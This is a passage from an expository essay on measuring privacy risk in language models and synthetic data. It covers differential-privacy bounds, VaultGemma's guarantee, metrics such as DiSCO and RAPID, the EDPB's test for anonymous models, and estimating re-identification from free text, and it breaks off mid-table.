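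Cohen and Nissim regard their test as a minimum requirement, since a method can pass it and still be unsafe. A single exact count passes, but a series may not. If only one person in a dataset was born on 15 March, the number of vegans born on 15 March is 1 or 0 and reveals whether that person is vegan. Each further count can reveal another fact about them. Suppressing small counts doesn't solve this, because an attacker can ask for the number of people who meet the condition or belong to some large group.

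### One bound for three attacks

The attacker in Kulynych and colleagues' theorem knows the training procedure and every record but one, and has a probability for each possible version of the missing record. After seeing the output, this attacker may try to single out the missing record with a predicate, guess one of its attributes, or reconstruct it to within some chosen margin of error. The baseline is the success rate of the best guess without the output. For all three attacks,

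success ≤ 1 − f(baseline)

The gain is therefore at most 1 − f(baseline) − baseline. The largest value of this limit over all baselines is η (eta). For an (ε, δ) guarantee, η is at most (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

Under pure differential privacy with ε = 1, an attacker's success rate is at most the smaller of e × baseline and 1 − (1 − baseline)/e.

| Baseline | Highest possible success | Highest possible gain |
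|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.017 |
| 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.06 |

Here η is about 0.46, a gain that only an attacker with a baseline near 0.27 could achieve. The general formula does not always give the tightest limit. For a yes-or-no fact at even odds, it gives 0.82, but Kulynych and colleagues prove a limit of 0.73.

They also use "re-identification" and "singling out" interchangeably, although they acknowledge that singling out is only a necessary condition for re-identification. An attacker who has a description that fits one record still has to link it to a person. The bound still holds, because limiting the risk of singling out also limits the risk of re-identification.

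### Why the proof needs no list

The proof takes one particular version of the target's record, z, and compares training with z to training without it. An attack is only a further calculation on the trained model, so differential privacy also applies to the attack's result. If the attack succeeds against z with probability p when z was not in the training data, it succeeds with probability at most 1 − f(p) when z was.

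The attacker doesn't know which version of the record is true, so we average over all the versions, weighting each by the probability the attacker assigns to it. Because 1 − f is concave, the average of its values is no greater than its value at the average of p.

That average is the attacker's success against a model that learned nothing from the target's record. The attacker can't use such a model to beat their best prior guess, so the average is at most the baseline. Since 1 − f never decreases as its argument increases, replacing the average with the baseline still gives a valid upper bound.

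The proof never divides facts into quasi-identifiers and sensitive attributes. The attacker's knowledge affects only the baseline, and η holds for every baseline. η therefore requires no estimates about attackers, unlike Orooji and Knapp's score.

Kulynych and colleagues show that η also limits memorisation. They score a model's performance on a text from 0 to 1, for example by the probability it gives to Ruth's telephone number after her name. They measure memorisation as the average score when her text is in the training data minus the average when another text replaces it. This difference can't exceed η for any such score.

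### The census and a film-review classifier

The US Census Bureau added noise to its 2020 results to make them differentially private. For the state-level data, ε is 10.6 and δ is 10^−10. A standard conversion of these values gives a worst-case gain of more than 99 percentage points, which would mean almost no protection. An earlier method based on Rényi differential privacy, which measures the distance between output distributions differently, gives 73 points. Kulynych and colleagues get 52 points from the trade-off curve. The published data is the same in each case, so the older figures overstated the risk.

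They also report a gain of less than 0.001 percentage points for an attacker trying to infer a condition that affects 1 person in 10,000. This is doubtful evidence of protection. If the baseline is 1 in 10,000, their general formula can't give a figure that low. The limit on the gain is a concave function of the baseline and reaches 52 points at a baseline no higher than 0.48, so at 0.0001 it must be at least 0.01 points. For a single addition of Gaussian noise with the same η, the limit would be about 1 point, enough for the attacker's success rate to rise a hundredfold. If the baseline is instead the accuracy of always answering "no", it is 99.99%, and even an attack that found every patient would gain only 0.01 points.

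In their other main case study, Kulynych and colleagues used DP-SGD to fine-tune GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. (Fine-tuning is further training on a narrow task.) They required a worst-case gain of at most 0.15. Under the older calculation, this takes so much noise that the classifier is right 52% of the time, little better than chance. The new calculation allows about 20% less noise at the same risk, and accuracy rises to 70%. However, the guarantee covers only the reviews, not the text on which OpenAI originally trained GPT-2.

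### Choosing a baseline and an ε

A publisher can make a release look safer than it is by choosing a convenient baseline. With an ε of 1, an attacker who starts at 0.01 can gain at most 1.7 percentage points, while one who starts at 0.27 can gain up to 46. Kulynych and colleagues warn about this, using the example of a medical dataset that includes HIV status. A marketer who targets nobody in particular would start from the prevalence in the general population. A journalist who has looked up one patient would start from that patient's demographics, and might have a much higher baseline. The safest option is to report η, which no choice of baseline can lower, but it may greatly exaggerate the risk from an attacker like the marketer.

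Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez object to differential privacy more broadly. They argue that when ε is large, the guarantee is so weak that someone still has to test the release for disclosure, and avoiding those tests was the main reason to want a guarantee. They argue that when ε is small, the noise ruins the data, partly because it has to protect people with common values who were never at much risk. They note that the inventors of differential privacy consider ε safe up to 1, and that some applications use more than 50.

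The census calculation partly answers this, since an ε of 10.6 means a gain of 52 points, not 99, though 52 is still large. Kulynych and colleagues also cite experiments in which an ε above 10 was enough to stop practical reconstruction attacks, probably because real attackers know far less than the one in the theorem. These results are encouraging, but they are evidence from testing, which Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez say a large ε requires.

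### A limit on training, not a measurement of a model

None of these numbers measures what a particular model has memorised. Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anonymization* that under differential privacy, privacy is a property of the procedure, whereas in law, anonymity is a property of the data. The probabilities in the theorem are averages over the random noise in training, so a single run may be worse than the average.

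An extreme example is a procedure that publishes Ruth's record one time in five and otherwise publishes nothing. Its η is only 0.2, but whenever it publishes the record, everyone learns her diagnosis. Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on η is weak protection on its own. A publisher should also report ε and δ, because any δ below 0.2 rules this procedure out.

Defenders of the bound can reply that a guarantee about the training procedure holds wherever people use the model and against attacks nobody has invented yet, while a test of a finished model covers only the attacks the testers tried. This is a good reason to train models with differential privacy. But η doesn't measure memorisation, since a model may have memorised far less than η allows, and η is the same for texts the model has memorised and texts it hasn't.

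Most deployed language models have no useful limit to report. Their developers trained them without differential privacy, so nobody has proved an η below 1. Extraction tests can show that such a model has memorised something, but they can't prove a limit.

### What VaultGemma guarantees

VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters that Google released in September 2025, is an exception. In the announcement, *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) call it the most capable model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its developers used DP-SGD for all of the pre-training, the long first stage in which a model reads most of its text. The technical report, also titled *VaultGemma* (2025), explains that using DP-SGD only for fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. The model may already have memorised personal details in pre-training, and private fine-tuning doesn't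 erase them.

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly a page and a half of text, with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10^−10. These two bounds alone give an η of about 0.76, although the full trade-off curve would give a lower value.

The developers packed text into sequences of equal length, so one sequence may contain several short documents or part of a long one. They also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. Protecting all seven copies of a short document together means multiplying ε by seven, to 14, and the same formula then gives an η above 0.9999. This value is also pessimistic, but the published guarantee is clearly much weaker for repeated documents than the headline figure suggests.

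The developers also tested VaultGemma directly by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and checking whether it continued with the next 50. It never did, even approximately, whereas every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy reproduced some of its training text. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi object that this test probably misses the sequences most likely to be memorised. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or nearly 13 billion sequences, so a million samples cover less than 0.01% of them. A text that appears forty times is much more at risk than one that appears once, but it would probably not be in the sample.

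Private training considerably reduced VaultGemma's factual accuracy. The model answered 11% of questions correctly in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size, and 6% for a version of GPT-2. The developers estimate that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that, as measured by FactScore, an average of 40% of VaultGemma's statements on science topics were correct, against 50% for Gemma 3. Some of the gap may come from VaultGemma's use of Gemma 2's older training data and methods. But private training would be expected to reduce factual accuracy, because DP-SGD limits what a model can learn from any one sequence, whether the sequence contains a private diagnosis or the answer to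 a quiz question.

### One person in many documents

The most serious difficulty for personal data is the privacy unit, meaning whatever the guarantee treats as one record. If Ruth appears in forty documents, a guarantee for each document does not cover Ruth herself. The VaultGemma report describes differential privacy as limiting the influence of any single document or user's data, but VaultGemma's guarantee covers neither a whole document nor a user.

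A larger unit would protect more of each person's data. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making differentially private synthetic data, recommends protecting everything from one user, or an even larger unit, whenever possible. In a collection of emails, the unit might be all the messages one person sent. Larger units make training harder because the noise has to hide the influence of much more text. Even protecting all of Ruth's messages doesn't fully protect her if her sister writes an email about Ruth's illness, because that email counts as her sister's data.

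Kulynych and colleagues accept that defining a unit that protects individuals is often impractical for text from the open internet, and that their bound would then describe the risk to a document. For the bound to cover Ruth, a developer would have to find every passage about her, including those that mention only her street and her job, and so would have to decide which facts identify her. The proof doesn't require a list of identifying facts, but preparing the data this way requires something very like one.

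Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) argue in *Beyond Indistinguishability* that differential privacy limits how much training on a text raises the chance that a model will produce it, but not the chance itself. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on company emails and found fragments that the model was likely to produce even though training had raised their probability only slightly. How much this matters also depends on the choice of unit. It is a serious problem for copyright, because a publisher may object to any copy of a famous book, but it matters less for personal data, since a model that only guesses well from general knowledge discloses nothing.

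A worst-case bound can miss a disclosure when the unit it covers is too small. Suppose forty training documents all mention Ruth's diabetes. If the developer removes one, the model can still learn her diagnosis from the other thirty-nine, so any single document adds almost nothing to the risk. The model could satisfy a strict guarantee for each document and still reveal her diagnosis to anyone who asks.

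## The case for keeping the measures separate

A publisher can also report a separate number for each kind of disclosure instead of combining the risks. The main argument for this is that different kinds of disclosure need different remedies. Removing Otto's record from the clinic's table protected him but not Ruth, whose whole group has diabetes. To protect Ruth, the clinic would have to add patients with other diagnoses to her group, which would not protect Otto. With one score for the whole table, the clinic would know that something was wrong, but not which remedy to use.

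The attackers also differ, since someone who has downloaded the model's parameters has more options than a stranger who types questions into a chatbot. A filter that blocks exact copies of training text may keep the stranger from getting a patient's letter word for word, but it won't stop a paraphrase. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the filter out. A developer who measures each route separately can see how much protection the filter provides.

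European law also treats identification and sensitivity as separate questions. The GDPR applies only if information relates to someone identifiable. Stricter rules then apply to some kinds of facts, such as genetic data. Orooji and Knapp's score falls to zero when a fact isn't sensitive, so it can't show whether the law applies.

### Unique records in synthetic data

Statisticians who work with synthetic data already report separate measures. Their position resembles that of a language model's developer, because the public sees the output of a fitted model rather than the original records. A statistical office fits a model to its records and publishes only artificial records that the model generates. No published record belongs to a real person, but the model may have learned enough detail for its output to reveal information about some real people.

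In *Practical privacy metrics for synthetic data*, Raab, Nowok and Dibben (2026) recommend two measures to users of synthpop, their software for generating synthetic data. Both measures start from a list of quasi-identifiers and are percentages of the original records.

RepU, short for "replicated uniques", measures identity disclosure. It is the percentage of original records whose combination of quasi-identifiers occurs exactly once in the original data and once in the synthetic data. The worked example uses 5,000 records from a Polish survey on quality of life, with sex, age, region and size of town as the quasi-identifiers. In the original data, 2,419 people (48.38%) have a unique combination. Of these combinations, 1,134 appear in the synthetic data and 743 are also unique there, so RepU is 14.86%.

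An attacker who looks up one of those 743 people finds exactly one match and may mistake it for the person's own record, but the record is artificial and the match may be a coincidence. Suppose a combination is common enough in Poland to turn up, on average, once in every two samples of 5,000 people. If it is unique in one sample, it will also be unique in a second, separate sample about 30% of the time. In the synthpop example, the rate is 743 out of 2,419, or 31%. A RepU of this size could therefore arise even if the software had copied nobody, so without a baseline it is weak evidence of memorisation.

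DiSCO ("disclosive in synthetic, correct in original") measures attribute disclosure. For each original record, the software follows the steps an attacker might take. It looks for the person's quasi-identifiers in the synthetic data, checks whether all the matching synthetic records agree on the sensitive attribute, and then checks whether that value is true of the person. When the sensitive attribute is a depression score, 64.9% of people have a match in the synthetic data, 34.2% have matches that all share one score, and 9.5% have matches that all share the correct score, which makes DiSCO 9.5%. In the original data, the same quasi-identifiers would reveal the scores of 53.3% of people.

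When a synthetic group points to a single depression score, the score is wrong 72% of the time. An attacker who has only the synthetic data can't tell which groups are right. This uncertainty gives people some protection, but a false belief about someone's mental health can also harm them.

### Disclosures that anyone could have guessed

DiSCO is much higher for some other attributes in the survey, at 37% for marital status and 53% for a question about working abroad. Most of the apparent disclosures about working abroad are easy to guess, because 89% of respondents answered "no" and that answer accounts for 95% of the disclosures. Marital status is often just as easy to guess. For example, 91 of the 92 people aged 19 were single.

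The software flags an answer that accounts for more than 90% of the apparent disclosures, if there are at least 50 of them. It also flags pairs such as "aged 19" and "single" if the age alone would correctly predict the answer in over 80% of the apparent disclosures at that age. The user then decides whether to exclude the flagged cases. Raab and colleagues also try this on a US census extract of almost 50,000 people. Excluding the answer "United States" reduces DiSCO for native country from 13.55% to 0.08%, and excluding people who had no capital gains reduces DiSCO for capital gains from 19.87% to zero.

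An earlier version of the software counted a disclosure only if a single synthetic record matched the person. Raab and colleagues dropped this simpler rule because it missed small groups whose members all share the same correct value, such as Ruth's group of three.

Excluding obvious answers is a rough substitute for subtracting a baseline. It is easy to explain to a data holder, but it either excludes an answer or counts it in full, so an answer just below the 90% cutoff counts as though nobody could have guessed it. Raab and colleagues chose the cutoffs because they seemed reasonable, and would like more experience with other datasets.

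Both measures also depend on a fixed list of quasi-identifiers. Raab and colleagues describe their approach as in some sense the opposite of differential privacy, because the user has to specify what an attacker is likely to know. Keeping the measures separate avoids weighing one kind of disclosure against the other, but both still need the list.

### Predicting the sensitive attribute

DiSCO counts only groups that agree completely. Templ, Thees and Müller (2026), in *RAPID*, assume a more capable attacker, who trains a predictive model on the synthetic data and applies it to real people's quasi-identifiers. This attacker can use patterns of partial agreement, and can predict an income without first sorting incomes into bands.

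For an attribute with categories, let g be the probability that the attacker's model gives to a person's true value, and let b be the share of original records with that value. The person's score is

r = (g − b) / (1 − b)

A score of 1 means the attacker is certain and right, and a score of 0 means the attacker does no better than someone who knows only how common the value is. Suppose 60% of people are healthy, and the model gives three healthy people probabilities of 0.70, 0.85 and 0.55 of being healthy. Their scores are 0.25, 0.625 and −0.125. RAPID is the share of people whose score exceeds a cutoff, 0.3 by default, so here it is one in three. For a numerical attribute, the default is to count everyone whose predicted value is within 10% of the true one.

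The result depends heavily on the cutoff. On the US census extract, where the sensitive attribute is whether someone earns more than $50,000, RAPID is about 72% at a cutoff of 0.3 and below 5% at 0.9. Templ and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the cutoff and advise data holders to consider how sensitive the attribute is.

The baseline is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to measure memorisation. In Francis and Wagner's example, 98% of construction workers are men. If half the people in the data are men, a male construction worker scores (0.98 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.96, so he counts as at risk under RAPID even though the guess doesn't depend on his record. Templ and colleagues intend this, because they want to measure how often an attacker could be confidently right, not how much a person's own data contributes. An agency worried about profiling might reasonably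 prefer RAPID, but a high score is not evidence that a model has memorised anyone's data.

RAPID also has a baseline above zero. In a simulation where the relationships between variables were pure noise, it flagged 25% of the records. Templ and colleagues suggest shuffling the sensitive attribute and recalculating the measure many times to see how high it goes by chance, which seems a sensible precaution for every user.

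### Measures that disagree

*riskutility*, an R package, collects more than 30 risk measures, including DiSCO and RAPID. Its documentation distinguishes four threats: identity disclosure, attribute disclosure, membership disclosure and memorisation. It uses "memorisation" narrowly, to mean that a generator reproduces training records exactly or almost exactly.

One example in the documentation supports using several measures. The original data describe 500 invented people whose incomes are unrelated to their age, sex, education or region. One synthetic dataset consists of new people drawn independently of the originals. The other is a near-copy that keeps the original people but changes their ages by up to a year and their incomes by a few hundred.

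| Measure | Independent data | Near-copy |
|---|---|---|
| DCAP (rate of correct matches on income, minus a baseline) | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| RAPID | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Share of exact copies | 0 | 0 |

Only DCAP detects the near-copy. RAPID is slightly lower for the near-copy than for the harmless data, because income is unrelated to the other columns and a predictive model learns nothing useful even from a faithful copy. Someone who had run only RAPID would therefore have released the near-copy. The third measure finds no exact copies because the near-copy alters the incomes. Two of the three rows thus contradict the documentation's conclusion that the near-copy shows elevated risk on all types of measure.

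Another check in the package tests for memorisation by holding back some of the original records. If synthetic records tend to be closer to the records used to generate them than to those held back, the generator may have copied. On the independent data, this check gives a false alarm because it uses the wrong baseline. It finds that 81.4% of synthetic records are closer to the records used for generation, and it issues a warning because it treats 50% as the ideal. But 400 records were used for generation and only 100 were held back, so about 80% of the nearest records should be among the 400 by chance. The package's own simulation of chance gives an average of 80.5%.

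The package can also summarise its results, but the summaries are less helpful than the separate measures. A second example compares three synthetic versions of a survey: one generated independently, one moderately altered and one near-copy. A pass-or-fail report gives all three the same overall grade, "HIGH" risk. A composite risk score gives 0.67 to the independent version and 0.33 to the near-copy, although the documentation recommends publicly releasing the independent version and rejecting the near-copy. Rescaling may explain these scores, because the package puts every measure on a scale from 0 to 1 before combining them, which can make a trivial difference on one measure count as much as a large difference on another.

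### Combining precision and recall

Even two numbers about the same attack are hard to merge, because many attacks succeed against only a few people. Francis and Wagner cite a study of Netflix users that re-identified two of 50 targets with high confidence. Such an attack looks weak when averaged over all 50 targets, even though it is serious for the two people re-identified.

Francis and Wagner measure both precision and recall. Precision is the share of the attacker's predictions that are correct. Recall, as they use the word, is the share of targets about whom the attacker makes a prediction at all. The F1 score, their harmonic mean, is the usual way to combine them, but it treats them as interchangeable. An attack that makes predictions about 10% of people and is always right gets the same F1 as one that makes predictions about everyone and is right 10% of the time, but only the first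 is much of a threat.

Their own formula gives precision more weight. With precision P and recall R above 0.0001, and the settings they use for most of their illustrations, the score is

P × (1 − (log₁₀ R / −4)³)

They compute the score for the attack and for a baseline, then apply the same correction as RAPID, (attack − baseline) / (1 − baseline). They consider any result below 0.5 safe.

The formula still has to treat very different attacks as equal. An attack that is right half the time about everyone scores 0.5, and so does one that is always right about one person in 1,500. Francis and Wagner give the second figure as one in 676, but that comes from using an exponent of 2 instead of 3, so a small change in one setting more than doubles the number of people. They acknowledge that this equivalence isn't necessarily intuitive, but argue that a composite measure has to define one.

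DiSCO has the same problem. In the Polish survey, an attacker who trusts every synthetic group whose members all share one depression score makes a prediction about 34.2% of people and is right in 27.9% of those predictions. Multiplying these gives a DiSCO of 9.5%. An attacker who made predictions about only 9.5% of people and was always right would produce the same DiSCO. Before any baseline is applied, Francis and Wagner's formula gives the first attack a score of 0.28 and the second 0.98.

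Francis and Wagner tested their measure with 8,883 attacks on nine datasets in which they had swapped 20% of the values between records. In over 25% of cases, their measure classified an attack as risky and an older method classified it as safe. Most of the difference came from taking recall into account, and the rest from a better baseline. When they swapped 80% of the values, both methods classified every attack as safe. Ignoring recall can therefore change the classification of a weakly protected dataset, but the results don't show that the new classifications are right, because the only standard for judging them is the new score itself.

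Each score also covers only one attack, on one attribute, by an attacker with one set of known facts. Francis and Wagner suggest taking the highest score or counting the scores above a limit, but they leave the choice for future work. They expect data holders to check the precision and recall of each flagged attack before deciding.

### The European test for an anonymous model

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) applies separate conditions to AI models. Ireland's data protection authority had asked when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The answer matters to developers because the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information.

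According to the opinion, a model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data was used in training. The first is the likelihood that someone could extract personal data directly from the model, with little or no use of its query interface. The second is the likelihood of obtaining personal data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both cover all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

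A good result on one condition can't make up for a bad result on the other. The opinion notes that some protective measures make it harder to obtain personal data through queries but may do nothing to prevent direct extraction. An average of the two likelihoods would let a developer pass the test by improving only the chatbot's filter.

The words "any data subject" also rule out averaging risk over people. Francis and Wagner would still call a dataset strongly anonymous if an attack raised precision from 10% to 92% for one person in a thousand, because few attackers would bother with such a low success rate. But in a training set about a million people, an attacker could state the details of a thousand of them with 92% confidence, and it is hard to describe the risk to those people as insignificant.

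The opinion doesn't set a number for what counts as insignificant. Under it, authorities should look at the choice of training data, the training method (including differential privacy), internal audits and tests against several kinds of attack, including attribute inference, membership inference, reproduction of training data and reconstruction. Passing the tests shows only that a model resists the attacks they cover. Authorities may expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can use.

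The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), adopted for consultation in July 2026, mainly concern the stage before training. They recommend collecting less personal data and, where feasible, anonymising it or replacing it with synthetic data. The EDPB also took comments on its draft guidelines on anonymisation until 30 October 2026. The final anonymisation guidelines should affect how authorities apply the test for models, since under the 2024 opinion they should consider the most recent guidance on anonymisation.

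*It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, October 2026) describes the anonymisation draft's approach as specific to each recipient. The same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use. If this approach survives the consultation and authorities extend it to models, a developer may need separate results for each type of recipient as well as for each type of disclosure.

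### Somebody still has to decide

Supporters of a combined score can reply that a regulator or developer must eventually make one decision. Suppose tests show that one model reveals the telephone numbers of 20 people and another reveals the diagnoses of five. A developer who releases the first model instead of the second has implicitly decided that exposing five diagnoses is worse than exposing 20 telephone numbers. A combined score would make the weight given to each kind of disclosure public, so that patients, regulators and other developers could challenge it.

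This is a fair objection to reporting a list of numbers and then deciding by instinct. Raab and colleagues say nobody should expect a fixed rule for when synthetic data is safe to release, because the decision depends on the context. They may be right, but without a fixed rule, a person whose data is in the release cannot check how the data holder weighed the risks. A developer with more than 30 measures to choose from can also probably find several that make almost any release look safe.

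Separate limits, like those in the EDPB's opinion, partly answer the objection. A developer can require a model to stay below one limit for direct extraction and another for queries without deciding how to weigh one risk against the other. But someone has to set the limits, and they don't help the developer choose between several models that pass or find the least bad model when all of them fail.

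A developer who needs to rank models can publish the separate results and the weights used to combine them. A reader who thinks diagnoses deserve more weight can then recalculate the ranking, which would be impossible with the combined score alone.

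## Which facts identify a person in text that has no columns

Orooji and Knapp's weighted score needs no fixed list of quasi-identifiers, but it does need a table whose columns someone has already chosen. Free text has no columns. A passage about Ruth might mention her job, her limp, or the time she complained about a bus driver, and somebody could recognise her from any of these. Researchers can measure disclosure from text without first listing the identifying facts, but the methods they have tried replace the list with another assumption about what an attacker knows.

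### From a name to facts, and from facts to a name

An attacker with a language model writes what they know into a prompt and reads the continuation, just as an attacker with a table selects the rows that match what they know and reads the other columns. The prompt therefore serves as the known set K in the weighted score.

A prompt can start from a name, such as "Ruth Miller, who lives in North, suffers from". If the model continues with "diabetes" because of something in its training text, that is attribute disclosure. A prompt can also start from facts, such as "The nurse in North who keeps bees and has diabetes is called". If the model answers with Ruth's name and she is the right nurse, that is identity disclosure. A tester should try both directions, because a model trained to predict the next word may complete the first prompt and fail on the second if the training text always gives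 Ruth's name before her diagnosis.

A prompt can contain any fact, so the tester doesn't need a list of quasi-identifiers but still has to decide which prompts to write. Ten facts about Ruth make 1,024 possible combinations, and each can be worded in many ways. Extra facts in the prompt can lower the measured memorisation, so using all ten at once doesn't solve the problem.

The closest equivalent to Ruth's record is the set of all claims about her anywhere in the training text. Probably nobody has compiled such a set for text from the open internet, so most experiments use collections in which each document describes one person. Even then, matches are hard to count. A table row either has "nurse" in the occupation column or doesn't, but one document may call a woman a nurse and another may mention her night shifts on Ward 6. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah et al., 2025) gives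 this variety of wording as a reason why k-anonymity is difficult to apply to text.

### Facts that a redaction tool leaves behind

Xin and colleagues measured how much an attacker could learn from documents after software had removed the personal details. They used patient descriptions from US medical licensing exams and real conversations with ChatGPT. A language model split each original document into single claims, such as "the patient smokes". The attacker received three of these claims, chosen at random and reworded, and a search program found the sanitised document that best matched them. A language model then judged how much of the information in the original the attacker could recover from the match.

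After Microsoft's Azure tool had removed personal identifiers from the patient descriptions, an attacker could still recover 74% of the information. The attacker's three facts alone would have revealed 20%, so the sanitised text added 54 percentage points. A common measure that compares wording suggested much better privacy, with a score of 0.73 out of 1, but it scored unsanitised documents almost the same, at 0.71.

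The 74% is probably higher than it would be with real hospital notes. Patients in exam questions are invented and rarely have names, so the tool had little to remove. Even without sanitisation, the attacker recovered only 85%.

Xin and colleagues' comparison of different kinds of facts is more useful. The first three claims about a patient usually include age, sex and the main complaint, while the last three are often details such as laboratory results. The table shows how often the attacker found the right patient's document.

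| Facts the attacker knows | No sanitisation | Azure tool | Repeated rewriting by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three claims | 91% | 62% | 39% |
| Three random claims | 92% | 79% | 54% |
| Last three claims | 90% | 82% | 64% |

In the last column, GPT-4o tried to infer eight listed attributes, including age, sex and occupation, and then rewrote the text to hide them. This worked best against an attacker who knew facts of the listed kinds. An attacker who knew the laboratory results still found the right document 64% of the time. In the patient descriptions, the fixed list therefore protected mainly the attributes on it, but the ChatGPT conversations did not show this pattern.

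Drawing facts at random requires no list, but a patient's potassium level is then as likely to be drawn as the patient's age, even though an attacker is less likely to know it. Few attackers would know three laboratory results. A tester could instead draw each fact according to the probability that an attacker knows it, as in the corrected weighted score, but would then need the probabilities that Orooji and Knapp had to guess.

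### Words that only one patient uses

Rarity in the training text can also substitute for the list. In *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling*, Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal (2025) fine-tuned three BERT-type models, which learn by filling in hidden words, on hospital discharge summaries. They used software to find direct identifiers such as names and telephone numbers, and counted any word that appears in only one patient's documents as an indirect identifier. For example, "vertebra" is an indirect identifier for a patient if no other patient's documents contain it.

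By this definition, 60% of the distinct words in the collection were indirect identifiers, although they made up less than 3% of the running text. Half of the patients had more than 20 of these identifiers. No one could have listed most of these words beforehand.

Boutet and colleagues then counted how many identifiers of either kind each model predicted at least once. After 16 passes through the data, the largest model had predicted about 8% of them. When they replaced the direct identifiers with an "X" before training, the figure fell only to just under 6%. When they left all the words in the text but never trained the model to predict an identifier, the figure was about 1%. That 1% is also a rough baseline, since a model can sometimes predict a word like "vertebra" from general patterns in English.

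Another test tried to identify which patients were in the training data by counting how many of each patient's indirect identifiers the model predicted. With false alarms limited to 1%, it detected 31% of the patients after ordinary training and 27% after training without direct identifiers, so removing direct identifiers did little to hide who was in the data. The test detected about 2% when the model never had to predict identifiers during training.

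The method assumes an attacker who has the whole training collection, because nobody else could work out which words are unique to one patient. This is reasonable for a hospital that audits its own model before sharing it. But a word that is unique among a few hundred patients may be common elsewhere, and even a misspelling can count as an indirect identifier. The rule can also miss identifying combinations. If several patients are nurses and several have lupus, neither word counts as an indirect identifier, even if only one patient is a nurse with lupus. Boutet and colleagues can extend the rule to phrases, but phrases would still miss this combination if "nurse" and "lupus" appear pages apart.

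### Estimating how many people fit a description

A tester who wants to know whether a combination is rare in the world, and not just in the training text, can estimate how many people it fits. Take an invented town of 200,000 residents, where 1% are nurses and 0.5% have a certain illness. A text describes a nurse in the town who has the illness. If the two facts are unrelated, the expected number of matches is

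200,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 10

An attacker who could find all ten and picked one at random would be right about 10% of the time.

However, jobs and illnesses are often related. If nurses catch the illness from patients and 1.5% of them have it, there are 30 matches. If the illness usually forces people to stop nursing, and only 0.05% of working nurses have it, the expected number of matches is 1. In all three cases the town has 2,000 nurses and 1,000 people with the illness, and these totals alone would allow any number of matches from 0 to 1,000.

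Adding facts can make the error worse. Suppose the text also reveals that the nurse is a woman. Half of the residents are women, so a tester who treats the facts as unrelated would reduce the ten matches to five. But if 90% of the nurses with the illness are women, the right answer is nine. The correct calculation uses the share of nurses who have the illness, and then the share of nurses with the illness who are women:

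matches = population × P(nurse) × P(ill, given nurse) × P(woman, given nurse and ill)

Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, automate this calculation to protect people who include personal details in questions to a chatbot. A small model on the user's computer rewrites each question before sending it to a more powerful remote model. To judge how identifiable the user still is, a language model picks out the personal facts, orders them and identifies which depend on which. It then estimates the population and each percentage from what it learned in training, and the program multiplies them.

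To save time, the program treats some facts as unrelated. Li and colleagues note that this often makes the estimated number of matches too low, which errs on the side of caution. The estimate is too low for the woman who is a nurse, but too high for the illness that forces nurses to stop working, where the program would estimate ten matches instead of one. Li and colleagues are more concerned that nobody has checked the estimates against real population statistics. They tested only whether questions with more personal details got lower estimates. The correlation was −0.40, but they acknowledge that the method is almost bound to produce this result.

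The calculation also works only for facts with a known frequency. There are statistics on nurses, but none on people who once complained about a particular bus driver. The method this program builds on therefore starts by selecting facts that population statistics could cover. It leaves out the complaint, although that might identify Ruth to everyone who was on the bus. When a text doesn't contain enough information for an estimate, the program uses a default population of 400 million English speakers, so someone described by a strange and highly identifying detail could look completely anonymous.

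The estimate also assumes that the attacker can check every fact. Someone who knows who has the illness can narrow the search to the ten nurses, but someone with only a staff list must choose among 2,000. To account for this, a tester can calculate the number of matches separately for a colleague, a doctor and a stranger, but must then decide what each of them knows.

For a language model, the number of people who match a description is useful mainly as a baseline for prompts that give facts and ask for a name. If a description fits ten nurses, someone who knew all their names and guessed at random would be right one time in ten. A model that names the right nurse nine times out of ten is using information that isn't in the description.

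### Counting the candidates an attack cannot rule out

A tester can run an attack and count the candidates it leaves, instead of asking how many people fit a description. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to turn the attack's ranking of candidates into a shortlist that contains the right person with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

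The attack gives each candidate a confidence score, and the scores add up to 100%. The tester runs it on, say, 100 documents whose subjects are known. For each document, the tester adds the right person's score to the scores of everyone ranked higher. If the top two candidates score 50% and 20%, and the right person is second, the total is 70%. The tester then sorts the 100 totals from lowest to highest and uses the 96th as the cutoff.

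Suppose the cutoff is 80%. For a new document, the attack gives its top four candidates 50%, 20%, 10% and 5%. The running totals are 50%, 70%, 80% and 85%, so the first three candidates are on the shortlist. Across many new documents, these shortlists will include the right person at least 95% of the time, even if the attack's confidence figures are poor, as long as the new documents resemble the test documents and the right person is among the candidates.

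Huang and colleagues tried the method on 1,268 court cases, varying how much the attacker knew about each candidate. Direct identifiers were masked in one version of the released text and quasi-identifiers in another.

| What the attacker has on each candidate | Median shortlist, direct identifiers masked | First guess correct | Median shortlist, quasi-identifiers masked | First guess correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
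| Basic case metadata | 1,268 | 5.2% | 1,268 | 0.3% |
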